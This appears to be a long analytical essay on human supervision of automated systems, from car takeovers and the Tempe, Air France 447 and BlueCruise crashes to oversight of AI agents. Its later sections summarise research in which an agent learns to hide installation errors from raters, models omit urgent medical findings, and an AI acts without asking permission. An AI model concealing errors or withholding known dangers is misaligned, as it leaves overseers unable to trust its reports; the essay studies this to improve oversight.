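Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering and 4.12 seconds to deal with something ahead, but their tests do not really establish either figure. Both figures start from 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers took over from a car that had not recognised an obstacle. Li and colleagues added 0.47 seconds, the time one car's warning allowed, to get the first figure, and 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time from Zhang and colleagues, to get the second. But the test drivers had instructions to wait until a collision was no more than 2 seconds away, so the 1.40 seconds mostly reflects the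 instructions. The second figure is also too short for anyone slower than average, because it includes an average takeover time. The useful result is that the warnings came late, although tests of only two cars cannot show how common the problem is.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise, and the investigation by the NTSB shows what she and the software were doing in the last seconds:

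| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
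| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path, and the software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

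Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it was concerned that the software would mistake harmless objects for hazards and brake violently. When the software detected a need for hard braking, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that it was waiting. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash within the limits Uber had set. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which Volvo's simulations suggested might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

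About 19 minutes earlier on the same drive, the software had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control 3 seconds later, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments. The alert before the crash came in the last fifth of a second, so the same response would have been almost 3 seconds too late. She began to steer about a second after she looked up, so she did not miss the chance to prevent the crash by reacting slowly. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving she had looked down toward it about a third of the time.

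The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Investigators who visited the site at night judged the street lighting good enough to see her by. But their estimate does not include any time the operator might have spent waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself, as many drivers on Volvo's track did. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the system normally handled other road users on its own. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time, but with less to spare than the estimate implies.

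The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing factor. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which would have shortened their movement to the controls once they decided to act. It recorded operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one.

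### What pilots lose without practice

The operator in Tempe needed time far more than skill, since any experienced driver knows how to brake for a pedestrian. Pilots who take over from automation may have to do something difficult that they have not done for years. Bainbridge expected people who only watch a process to gradually lose both the skill of controlling it and the knowledge of how it works.

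In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the usual automation, then by hand, both with and without the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Their skills in scanning the instruments and handling the controls had held up fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as recognising a failed instrument or deciding on the next navigation step. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

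Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that following what the automation does may help preserve the knowledge. The study also tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so it does not show whether they would have done better years earlier. Some may never have been good at the tasks they found difficult.

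If the result is right, Bainbridge's worry about lost manual skill applies less to experienced pilots than her worry about lost knowledge does. Regular practice at landing by hand would then address only part of the problem. Pilots also need practice in working out the aircraft's situation when the displays that usually show it are missing or wrong.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had just left the cockpit for a rest. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable. The autopilot disconnected with an audible alarm, and about a second later one of the two co-pilots said he had the controls.

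This was an extremely fast takeover by the measure used in driving research. But the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning sounded, and the wings then lost most of their lift. The aircraft fell for more than three minutes with its nose still raised. It hit the ocean about four minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

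The blocked tubes had cleared within about a minute. A crew that had held a steady pitch and engine power would very probably have kept the aircraft flying until the readings came back. But the pilots had to work out, at night and in turbulence, which of their conflicting instruments to believe. Losing reliable speed data had also switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual automatic stall protection. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and he did not identify the stall either.

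An aircraft at cruising altitude is usually far from the ground and other obstacles, so its crew may have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. But a driver who looks up can normally see the danger and knows how to respond, while pilots often have to infer it from instruments, some of which may be wrong because of the same fault that disconnected the autopilot. The extra minutes help only if the crew diagnose the problem correctly. Near the ground, pilots may have to make that difficult diagnosis without the extra time, as the Turkish Airlines crew did.

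The finding that pilots keep their manual skills is less reassuring for takeovers like the one on Air France 447, which probably demanded some skills the co-pilots had never had a chance to learn. The co-pilot's control movements were too large for the thin air at high altitude, where airliners almost always fly on autopilot. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

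## Measures meant to make supervision work

Most aids for supervisors improve only one of the steps in rescuing a system when its automation fails. A camera that monitors a driver may help with attention, but monitoring attention will not teach an airline pilot to fly by hand at high altitude. Other designs reduce the need for rescue. All of these approaches have drawbacks, often the loss of some of the convenience people wanted from the automation.

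### Cameras that watch the driver

A driver monitoring system uses a camera to judge where the driver is looking and issues reminders to watch the road. Ford includes one in BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in crashes eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered to avoid the collision in either crash. The NTSB investigated both and found that the monitoring system had not caught the drivers' inattention.

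BlueCruise gives its first alert when the driver has looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver does not look up, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds restarts the count. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert. That driver's eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 160 metres each time they looked away.

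In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February, a Honda was standing in the centre lane of a lit, straight stretch of Interstate 10. An approaching driver could see it for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before, when the Honda was already in view. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last 5 seconds:

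| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

By this count he watched the road for 1 second out of 5, although another passage in the NTSB's report gives a total of no more than 0.4 seconds. Each look reset the timer, and the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. He later told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Shortly before the crash, a woman driving manually had come upon the same Honda and changed lanes in time.

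Each of his looks at the screen in those 5 seconds lasted less than 2 seconds, the longest single glance at an in-car device that NHTSA's guidelines recommend. But the NTSB calculated that his eyes were off the road for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the longer looks away that set off the two alerts.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter test. For top marks, a car must alert the driver after a single look away of 3 seconds, and also when shorter looks add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The driver has to watch the road for 2 seconds to reset the 10-second count. A system built this way would have given each of the San Antonio alerts at least 2 seconds earlier, and would not have counted the brief looks at the end as attention. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received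 two alerts and gone back to the screen both times.

In the Philadelphia crash, at about 3:15 a.m. on 3 March, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. A picture it took 2 seconds before the crash shows her upright with her eyes open, holding what looks like a phone. Investigators had another driver hold a phone at the top of the wheel in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at it, the system classified him as looking at the road, because its camera faces the driver and does not capture what is between the wheel and the windscreen. The system is also not designed to detect drunkenness, and the NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. She was driving at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the car detected the stopped vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before hitting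 it.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new partially automated cars, and that Ford build it into its new models. The monitoring would warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up to too much time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts early enough to keep each look away short. The NTSB cannot compel either of them to act, but in its letters it asked both to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

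These two crashes do not show how often driver monitoring works, since investigators do not see the crashes it prevents. Even a perfect camera would only get drivers to look at the road. In Volvo's test-track experiments, some drivers were looking at an obstacle and still hit it because they expected the car to deal with it. Stricter monitoring also means more alerts, including some for drivers who looked away at a harmless moment, and people who find alerts pointless may start to ignore them.

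### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel saves them the time of reaching for it and might also keep their minds on steering. In an experiment by Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) on partial automation, drivers took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering after a silent failure if their hands were on the wheel, and 8.5 seconds if their hands were off it. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted out of its lane. Reaching for the wheel takes less time than the almost 5-second difference between the groups, so the hands-on drivers probably also noticed the failure sooner, perhaps because they felt it.

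Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, found that keeping a hand on the wheel helped people respond to the first hazard the automation missed, but not the second. At Delft University of Technology, 26 people supervised a simulated car for under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside them. The automation failed to detect a fallen tree and, about a minute later, a stalled motorcycle. Ten of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on it. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries. When the motorcycle appeared, 2 people in each group failed to respond. Both groups looked away from the road about three-quarters of the time.

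In Volvo's experiments, a hands-on rule made no measurable difference. The drivers were watching the road and knew that they could steer or brake whenever they liked. Cabrall and colleagues suspect that some of their own participants were unsure what they were allowed to do, and having a hand already on the wheel may have removed that doubt. The three experiments suggest that the rule helps when the car drifts or the driver is busy with something else, but does little when the driver is waiting for the car to brake.

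Carmakers have trouble enforcing driver supervision. Many cars detect hands by the slight turning force they put on the wheel, and some people hang a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected this force for a total of 25 seconds. In a later study of everyday driving cited by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), drivers got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

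Some carmakers let the driver steer together with the automation, which yields to a light touch on the wheel. The car then wanders a little within its lane. Drivers notice this, and research cited by the NTSB found that it keeps them more engaged. The drawbacks are less exact steering and the loss of hands-free driving, which Ford sells by subscription.

### Letting people live through a failure

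Telling people that automation can fail seems to affect them less than seeing it fail. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin tested this with 96 drivers in Virginia (*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, 2021). Some drivers got an accurate description of how well the car could steer itself, and others got one that overstated or understated its ability. All of them drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. Halfway through the track drive, either the car left its lane or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one.

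Drivers trained to expect more from the car took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, regardless of what the car could do. But the training did not affect how fast drivers responded to the surprise. Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and left it to the cruise control. After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and gave less attention to the texts and videos.

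Experiencing a failure therefore seems to help drivers pay attention. The Delft results suggest that it also helps them respond. Of the 13 hands-off drivers, 10 did nothing about the tree but only 2 did nothing about the motorcycle, even though they had about 5 seconds to act for the tree and only about 2 for the motorcycle. However, this improvement came within a minute of the first failure, and Cabrall and colleagues do not expect the same on real roads, where hazards are much rarer. The change in Virginia also appeared within a single session of about four hours, and every driver had a surprise, so there was no comparison group to show how much drivers would have changed without one. Drivers may well relax again after a year of uneventful trips.

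Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator to practise handling faults. This is expensive, and Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Motorists have no comparable training. A carmaker could offer buyers an hour on a test track with a staged failure, but it would have to persuade them to attend and to return for more practice.

### Planted test signals

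Another way to keep supervisors alert is to give them more to find. Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, and almost no bag contains one. Many airports use software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener reports the weapon or passes the bag, the software shows that the weapon was not real.

Planting weapons makes targets less rare and lets screeners learn about their misses, which they hardly ever do otherwise. Their employers also learn how many planted weapons they catch. In the dashboard-clip experiments, the miss rate was about a third lower when one clip in ten contained a hazard than when one in a hundred did, and planted weapons might reduce screeners' misses by a similar amount. Screeners would also raise more false alarms, so staff would have to search more bags by hand.

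The planted signals need to resemble the dangers that get through. If the software inserts only guns seen from the side, screeners don't practice finding guns seen from other angles. Planting realistic signals is harder for supervisors of automation, because the failures that matter most may be ones the designers never thought of and so cannot plant.

Faking failures makes automation less reliable, unlike inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. An operator who has to redo the computer's work gets little benefit from it. In a moving car, a faked failure could also cause a crash. A carmaker could safely project a symbol onto the windscreen for the driver to respond to, but drivers might learn to watch for the symbol instead of for stopped trucks.

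### Displays of what the automation knows

If the automation can estimate its own confidence, a display can warn the driver when confidence is low, so that some failures are no longer silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's automation misses 100 dangers and that drivers without a display catch 50 of them. With the display, drivers pay more attention when confidence is low and catch 80 percent of the dangers, but they relax when it is high and catch only 20 percent. If the display shows low confidence during 60 of the 100 dangers, drivers catch 48 of those and 8 of the other 40, for a total of 56. If it shows low confidence during only 30, they catch 24 of those and 14 of the other 70, for a total of 38, which is fewer than they caught without the display.

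In this example, the display helps only if it shows low confidence during more than half of the dangers the car misses. That condition is hard to meet, because a system often misses a danger without showing low confidence. Ford's monitoring system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive with fairly high confidence. Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility often failed to detect that the cameras could not see.

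A display can also show which objects the car has detected. A driver who sees a truck through the windscreen but not on the display learns that the car is unlikely to brake for it. This helps the driver recognise the need to act, which a camera pointed at the driver cannot do. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested several displays projected onto the view ahead, with 48 people in a driving simulator. Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers after silent failures and that drivers' awareness of the situation played an important part.

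Drivers still have to notice when something is missing from the display, which people find hard, and checking the display can take their attention off the road. Seeing a truck on the display may also reassure them too much, since a car can detect an object without treating it as a threat. In Philadelphia, the Ford detected the stopped vehicle but did not request emergency braking because its confidence that the vehicle was a threat was too low.

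### A second sensor

A sensor that fails for different reasons can sometimes catch what the first one misses, without relying on a person at all. Investigators of the *Royal Majesty* grounding wanted the autopilot to compare its two position receivers for this reason. The benefit depends on what the machine does when its sensors disagree. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 10 percent of stationary vehicles, that each falsely reports one on 1 in 1,000 clear stretches of road, and that their errors are independent:

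| When the car brakes | Stationary vehicles missed | False braking on clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| If either sensor reports a vehicle | 1% | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Only if both report a vehicle | 19% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree misses more vehicles than it would with either sensor alone. Carmakers have reason to accept this because a car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway may be hit from behind. Ford's emergency braking needs high confidence from the camera and radar combined. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the detection 0.4 seconds before impact most likely came from the radar. That may not have been enough to trigger the brakes, and braking that late could have done little anyway.

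A car with two sensors could brake only when both detect an obstacle and sound a warning when just one does. A false warning does less harm than false braking, although drivers respond more slowly to an alarm that is often wrong. The second sensor makes the car more expensive, and it helps much less if fog or a shared fault affects both sensors.

### The person drives and the machine backs up

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles, so the person drives while the machine monitors and intervenes. The probability of a joint miss is still the product of two miss rates, but the person and the machine each have the job that suits them better. The machine's monitoring does not deteriorate after a month without incident, and a person who is steering has less opportunity to stop following the traffic.

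Cabrall and colleagues tried a broader version of this in the Delft simulator. Of their 91 participants, 26 supervised the automation as described above, about 50 drove with a backup, and the rest drove without any automation. All of them did the memory task. If a driver looked away for 3 seconds, the backup steered the car and slowed it down until the driver had watched the road for 4 seconds. For half of the drivers with a backup, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

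Drivers with a backup looked away 54 percent of the time, about as much as people driving without automation, while those supervising looked away 75 percent of the time. The supervisors failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters (31 percent) with the tree or the motorcycle. Drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid the hazard in 3 of 102 encounters (3 percent).

The collision results were much less favourable. With the backup, 45 of the 102 encounters ended in a collision, compared with none of the 24 encounters for people driving without automation. In 19 of the 45 collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from faults in how the experimental system worked. Engineers might be able to fix both problems, but the experiment did not show that they can.

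The 31 and 3 percent are also hard to compare, because the researchers looked for steering or braking in the recorded data for supervisors, while the experimenter judged by eye whether drivers with a backup were trying to avoid the hazard. The study does not report how many supervisors collided. It claims that the backup reduced the time cars spent off the road from 7 percent to 4, but its own statistical test leaves a fair chance that the difference was accidental. The study is good evidence that drivers stay more involved than supervisors, but weak evidence that this kind of backup prevents crashes.

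It also shows that a backup can annoy people. When looking away was enough to trigger the backup, the automation was in control 56 percent of the time, and drivers covered less distance. When there also had to be a danger on the road, the automation was in control 17 percent of the time. Among drivers who could see when the backup was active, satisfaction was 3.9 out of 10 with the first version and 6.3 with the second.

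*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018), an earlier Delft experiment with 31 people, compared a backup with the opposite arrangement, in which the car drove itself and handed the steering to drivers who looked away. Partially automated cars often do something similar, switching off when the driver is not paying attention. While participants changed a CD, the backup kept the car closer to the centre of its lane than they did by hand, and they preferred it to having the steering handed to them. The experiment tested only steering, at a fixed speed on an empty road, with automation that never failed.

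The main drawback of reversing the roles is that the person has to drive. Drivers may also learn to rely on the backup and look away more. For this reason, some participants in the 2020 study were not told about the backup, but this made no measurable difference in so short a test. Owners of a real car would soon discover the backup.

### Stopping without the driver's help

If the automation detects a problem and nobody responds, it can bring the machine to a safe state by itself. BlueCruise already slows or stops the car when a driver ignores every alert. This works even when the driver cannot respond to a reminder, for example after fainting. But something has to trigger it, and in San Antonio the driver's brief looks at the road kept the alerts from escalating that far. In Philadelphia, the system classified the driver as watching the road. A car also won't stop for a truck ahead that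 it does not detect.

Stopping can also put a car in new danger, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. The vehicles that the two Fords hit were all standing in a highway lane at night. A car that brakes to 6 mph or to a halt in its lane puts its occupants in much the same position, and drivers coming up behind may be relying on automation that responds poorly to stationary vehicles. Reaching the shoulder is safer, but the car needs sensors and software that can change lanes without help.

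### Narrower operating conditions

Designers can also stop the automation from working in conditions it handles badly. Ford does this by allowing hands-free driving only on mapped highways with separate entrance and exit ramps. The NTSB approved of this restriction because it does not depend on drivers reading or obeying the manual.

The permitted speeds were less restrictive. These Fords allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph their cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Emergency braking works separately, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver with no hands on the wheel could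 therefore be the only protection against hitting a stopped car at night, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

Lower speeds help the driver as well as the sensors. In Philadelphia, because of the shape of the road, a driver at 71 mph could see the stopped cars for at most about 5 seconds before reaching them. At the posted 45 mph, the driver would have had almost 8 seconds, and the car would have needed about two-fifths of the distance to stop with the same braking force. The NTSB asked Ford to limit speeding while BlueCruise is on and to keep drivers from switching off emergency braking. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

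Restricting automation to certain conditions means that people can use it less often and have to take over each time the car leaves those conditions. But the car announces these takeovers, and its designers know where they will happen. Drivers may also switch to a less restricted mode. For example, BlueCruise's hands-on mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

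## What the overseer of an AI system can see

Most remedies for inattentive drivers depend on the driver being able to look up and see the road directly, whatever the car has detected or missed. People who oversee AI systems often have no comparable view of what the system has done. For example, a company might have an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself using other software) reorganise its records overnight. In the morning, the manager responsible may see only a message from the agent that the job is finished. That manager is in much the same position as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who checked their GPS against a chart on which they had plotted positions from the GPS.

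### Six places to look

What overseers can see largely determines which dangers they can find. For example, an agent might copy a company's 20,000 customer records to a new server without noticing that the copying program skipped 412 customers whose names contain accented letters.

The final output is the new database, which opens normally and looks complete. An overseer who happens to search for a Mr Muñoz will find that he is missing, but one who scrolls through the first few pages probably won't notice. An output can reveal a danger the AI missed if the fault is visible in it and the overseer knows what a good result looks like.

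The agent's summary is less useful because it describes the job as the agent understood it, with all customers moved. A careful reader may wonder why it gives no count, but nothing in it points to the 412.

A log of actions records the agent's commands and the responses to them. If the copying program printed a line about 412 skipped rows among thousands of others, that line is in the log even though the agent overlooked it. The overseer still has to find it. The log also has to come from the software itself, because a log written by the agent is just a longer summary. If the program skips rows without printing anything, the log has no such line.

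Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the agent wrote that the copying program handles every alphabet, an overseer who knows better can catch the wrong assumption behind the missed danger. Written reasoning cannot describe a danger that the model never considered. The model produces this text too, and may leave out things that affected what it did.

Besides the model's text, researchers can examine its internal activity, the numbers its network computes at each step. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether a statement is true. If the network processed the line about skipped rows, the line may have left a trace in its internal activity even though the agent did nothing about it. But that activity cannot reveal the skipped rows if no sign of them reached the model.

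Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that such translation is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. An overseer who reads such a translation has to trust it, since nobody can check it just by looking at the numbers it translates.

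Finally, the overseer can look at the outside world, here the two databases. The old one has 20,000 customers and the new one has 19,588. These counts don't depend on what the agent noticed or wrote, so they are the closest the overseer gets to a driver's view through a windscreen. But somebody has to think of counting the customers and have access to both servers.

Some dangers can't be seen in any single output. An AI that screens loan applications might give a plausible reason for each refusal and still refuse one group of people too often. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs from overseers who look at data collected over days or weeks and can have the system retrained.

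### A life-threatening finding left out

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested what AI models leave out when a user asks about only one thing. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a small growth in the lung, called a nodule, and something much more urgent, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received each case under three separate instructions: report all clinically significant findings, give a detailed work-up of the nodule, or report only the nodule.

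When asked to report everything, the models reported the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned it. The models did the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so they would have scored well on a test of how well they assess nodules.

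A doctor who has only the report cannot recover the missing finding, however carefully they read it. The section on the nodule may be entirely correct, and it would look the same for a patient with nothing else wrong. GPT-4o did not mention the urgent finding in 92 percent of the cases that had one, and it would normally mention none in cases without one. By the rule for silent alarms, the lack of a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.92. A doctor who put the odds at 1 in 100 before reading the report should still put them at about 1 in 109 afterwards. The doctor can learn more by looking at the scan or asking a broader question.

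Shin then gave 24 of the cases to three larger models. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never mentioned the urgent finding under either narrow instruction, although many of its responses were empty and were excluded. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83 to 96 percent. Claude still mentioned it in 96 percent of cases when told not to mention any other finding and that doing so would count as a failure. In one response it called the problem "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore".

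Developers can apparently train models to avoid these omissions. The study has a single author, and two AI models judged whether each response mentioned the finding. The cases were text built from templates, and most of the models tested were no longer among the best by the end of 2026. A model that omits the finding when told to report only the nodule is also following instructions. The request for a detailed work-up worries me more, because a busy doctor might well phrase a question that way without meaning to exclude anything.

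### Missed or unreported

When an AI fails to report a danger, it may have missed the danger, as the copying agent did, or it may have the information and not pass it on. The overseer gets no warning in either case, but the remedies differ. If the AI has the information, a broader question, different training or a probe may bring it out. If it missed the danger, the overseer needs information from another source.

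Shin's experiment does not fully separate these causes. It counted only cases in which the same model reported the finding when asked for everything, so the models could recognise it, but they may not have done so while writing about the nodule. Claude Opus 4.8 clearly did, because it wrote about the finding.

An AI can also learn in training not to reveal what it knows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of results, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines mathematically what happens when these people see only part of what the AI did.

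In the main example, an agent installs software and the raters see only a log. One installation may fail and put an error in the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. The log then still shows a successful installation, but after a failed one it looks as if the agent had never tried. Raters who think hidden errors are unlikely prefer that log to one with an error in it, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors even if neither the raters nor the developers want this.

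Lang and colleagues proved that when training on such ratings produces behaviour worse than the best available, that behaviour has at least one of two faults. It may hide errors or otherwise lead raters to overestimate the results more than they would under the best behaviour. Or it may give up something of real value to keep raters from underestimating the results. For example, an agent may fill the log with details the user does not want because raters would otherwise assume it had skipped a step.

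The proof assumes that the AI sees everything, that what happened fully determines what the raters see, and that there are enough comparisons to learn the raters' preferences exactly. The raters may choose somewhat at random, but they tend to prefer whatever they believe went better. Real raters make other mistakes, so Lang and colleagues consider their analysis optimistic. But the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it.

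If developers know what raters believe when shown a given log, they can partly correct for those beliefs. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it three times, once by luck. In other cases, several goals fit the ratings equally well, and no correction can determine which one the raters have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a later paper, is also theoretical, but it makes correcting for raters' beliefs somewhat more practical. It describes those beliefs in terms of general features of the AI's behaviour instead of every possible sequence of events, and proposes using AI models to estimate them.

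### When each side knows something the other does not

A separate line of theory concerns when an AI should let a person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. If the person is rational and the robot is unsure what they want, the robot does best to wait. But this model assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

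Their example has an AI helping someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the deletion program it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

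| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person agrees. Over the four combinations, the average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The person and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still agrees only if the version is 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An AI with exactly the same goals as the person can therefore have a reason to act without permission. If the AI could also tell the person which code it had, the person would refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.

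Garber and colleagues proved that when the AI can communicate everything it has observed, always letting the person decide is among the best plans. But in some games, if the person gets more information or the AI can send a few more messages, the AI asks less often under the best plan. These results assume a single decision, a rational person who shares the AI's goal, no penalty for asking, and rules that both sides know.

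Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, added a penalty for asking and studied repeated decisions. In one example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which its operator cannot see. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. Reaching for the top shelf is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will treat the question as a warning, like a takeover request, and stop the robot when it asks. Tong shows that the operator can learn this over repeated rounds by watching outcomes or noticing when the robot asks.

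These models are of little use for dangers the AI has missed. Lang and colleagues assume that the AI sees everything, and Tong's robot always knows whether its proposal is hazardous. In the file-deletion game, the person knows something the AI doesn't, but can use it only when the AI asks. The better plan loses 1 by running legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have refused. The overseer of an AI needs a way to intervene without being asked, just as a driver can brake without a prompt from the car.

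### A second AI as monitor

Since people cannot read every log, companies often have one AI check another. Shin gave GPT-4o mini's nodule reports to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag critical findings the reports had omitted. GPT-4o mini had left out the urgent finding in all 24 cases, and Claude caught it every time. Claude also raised a false alert in 12 percent of 24 similar cases with no urgent finding.

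This worked because the second model received the original description of the scan along with the report. With the report alone, it would have been as unable as the doctor to see what was missing. The first model also left things out because of a narrow instruction that the second did not have. The result therefore does not show that a second AI will catch a danger that the first cannot recognise at all. That depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

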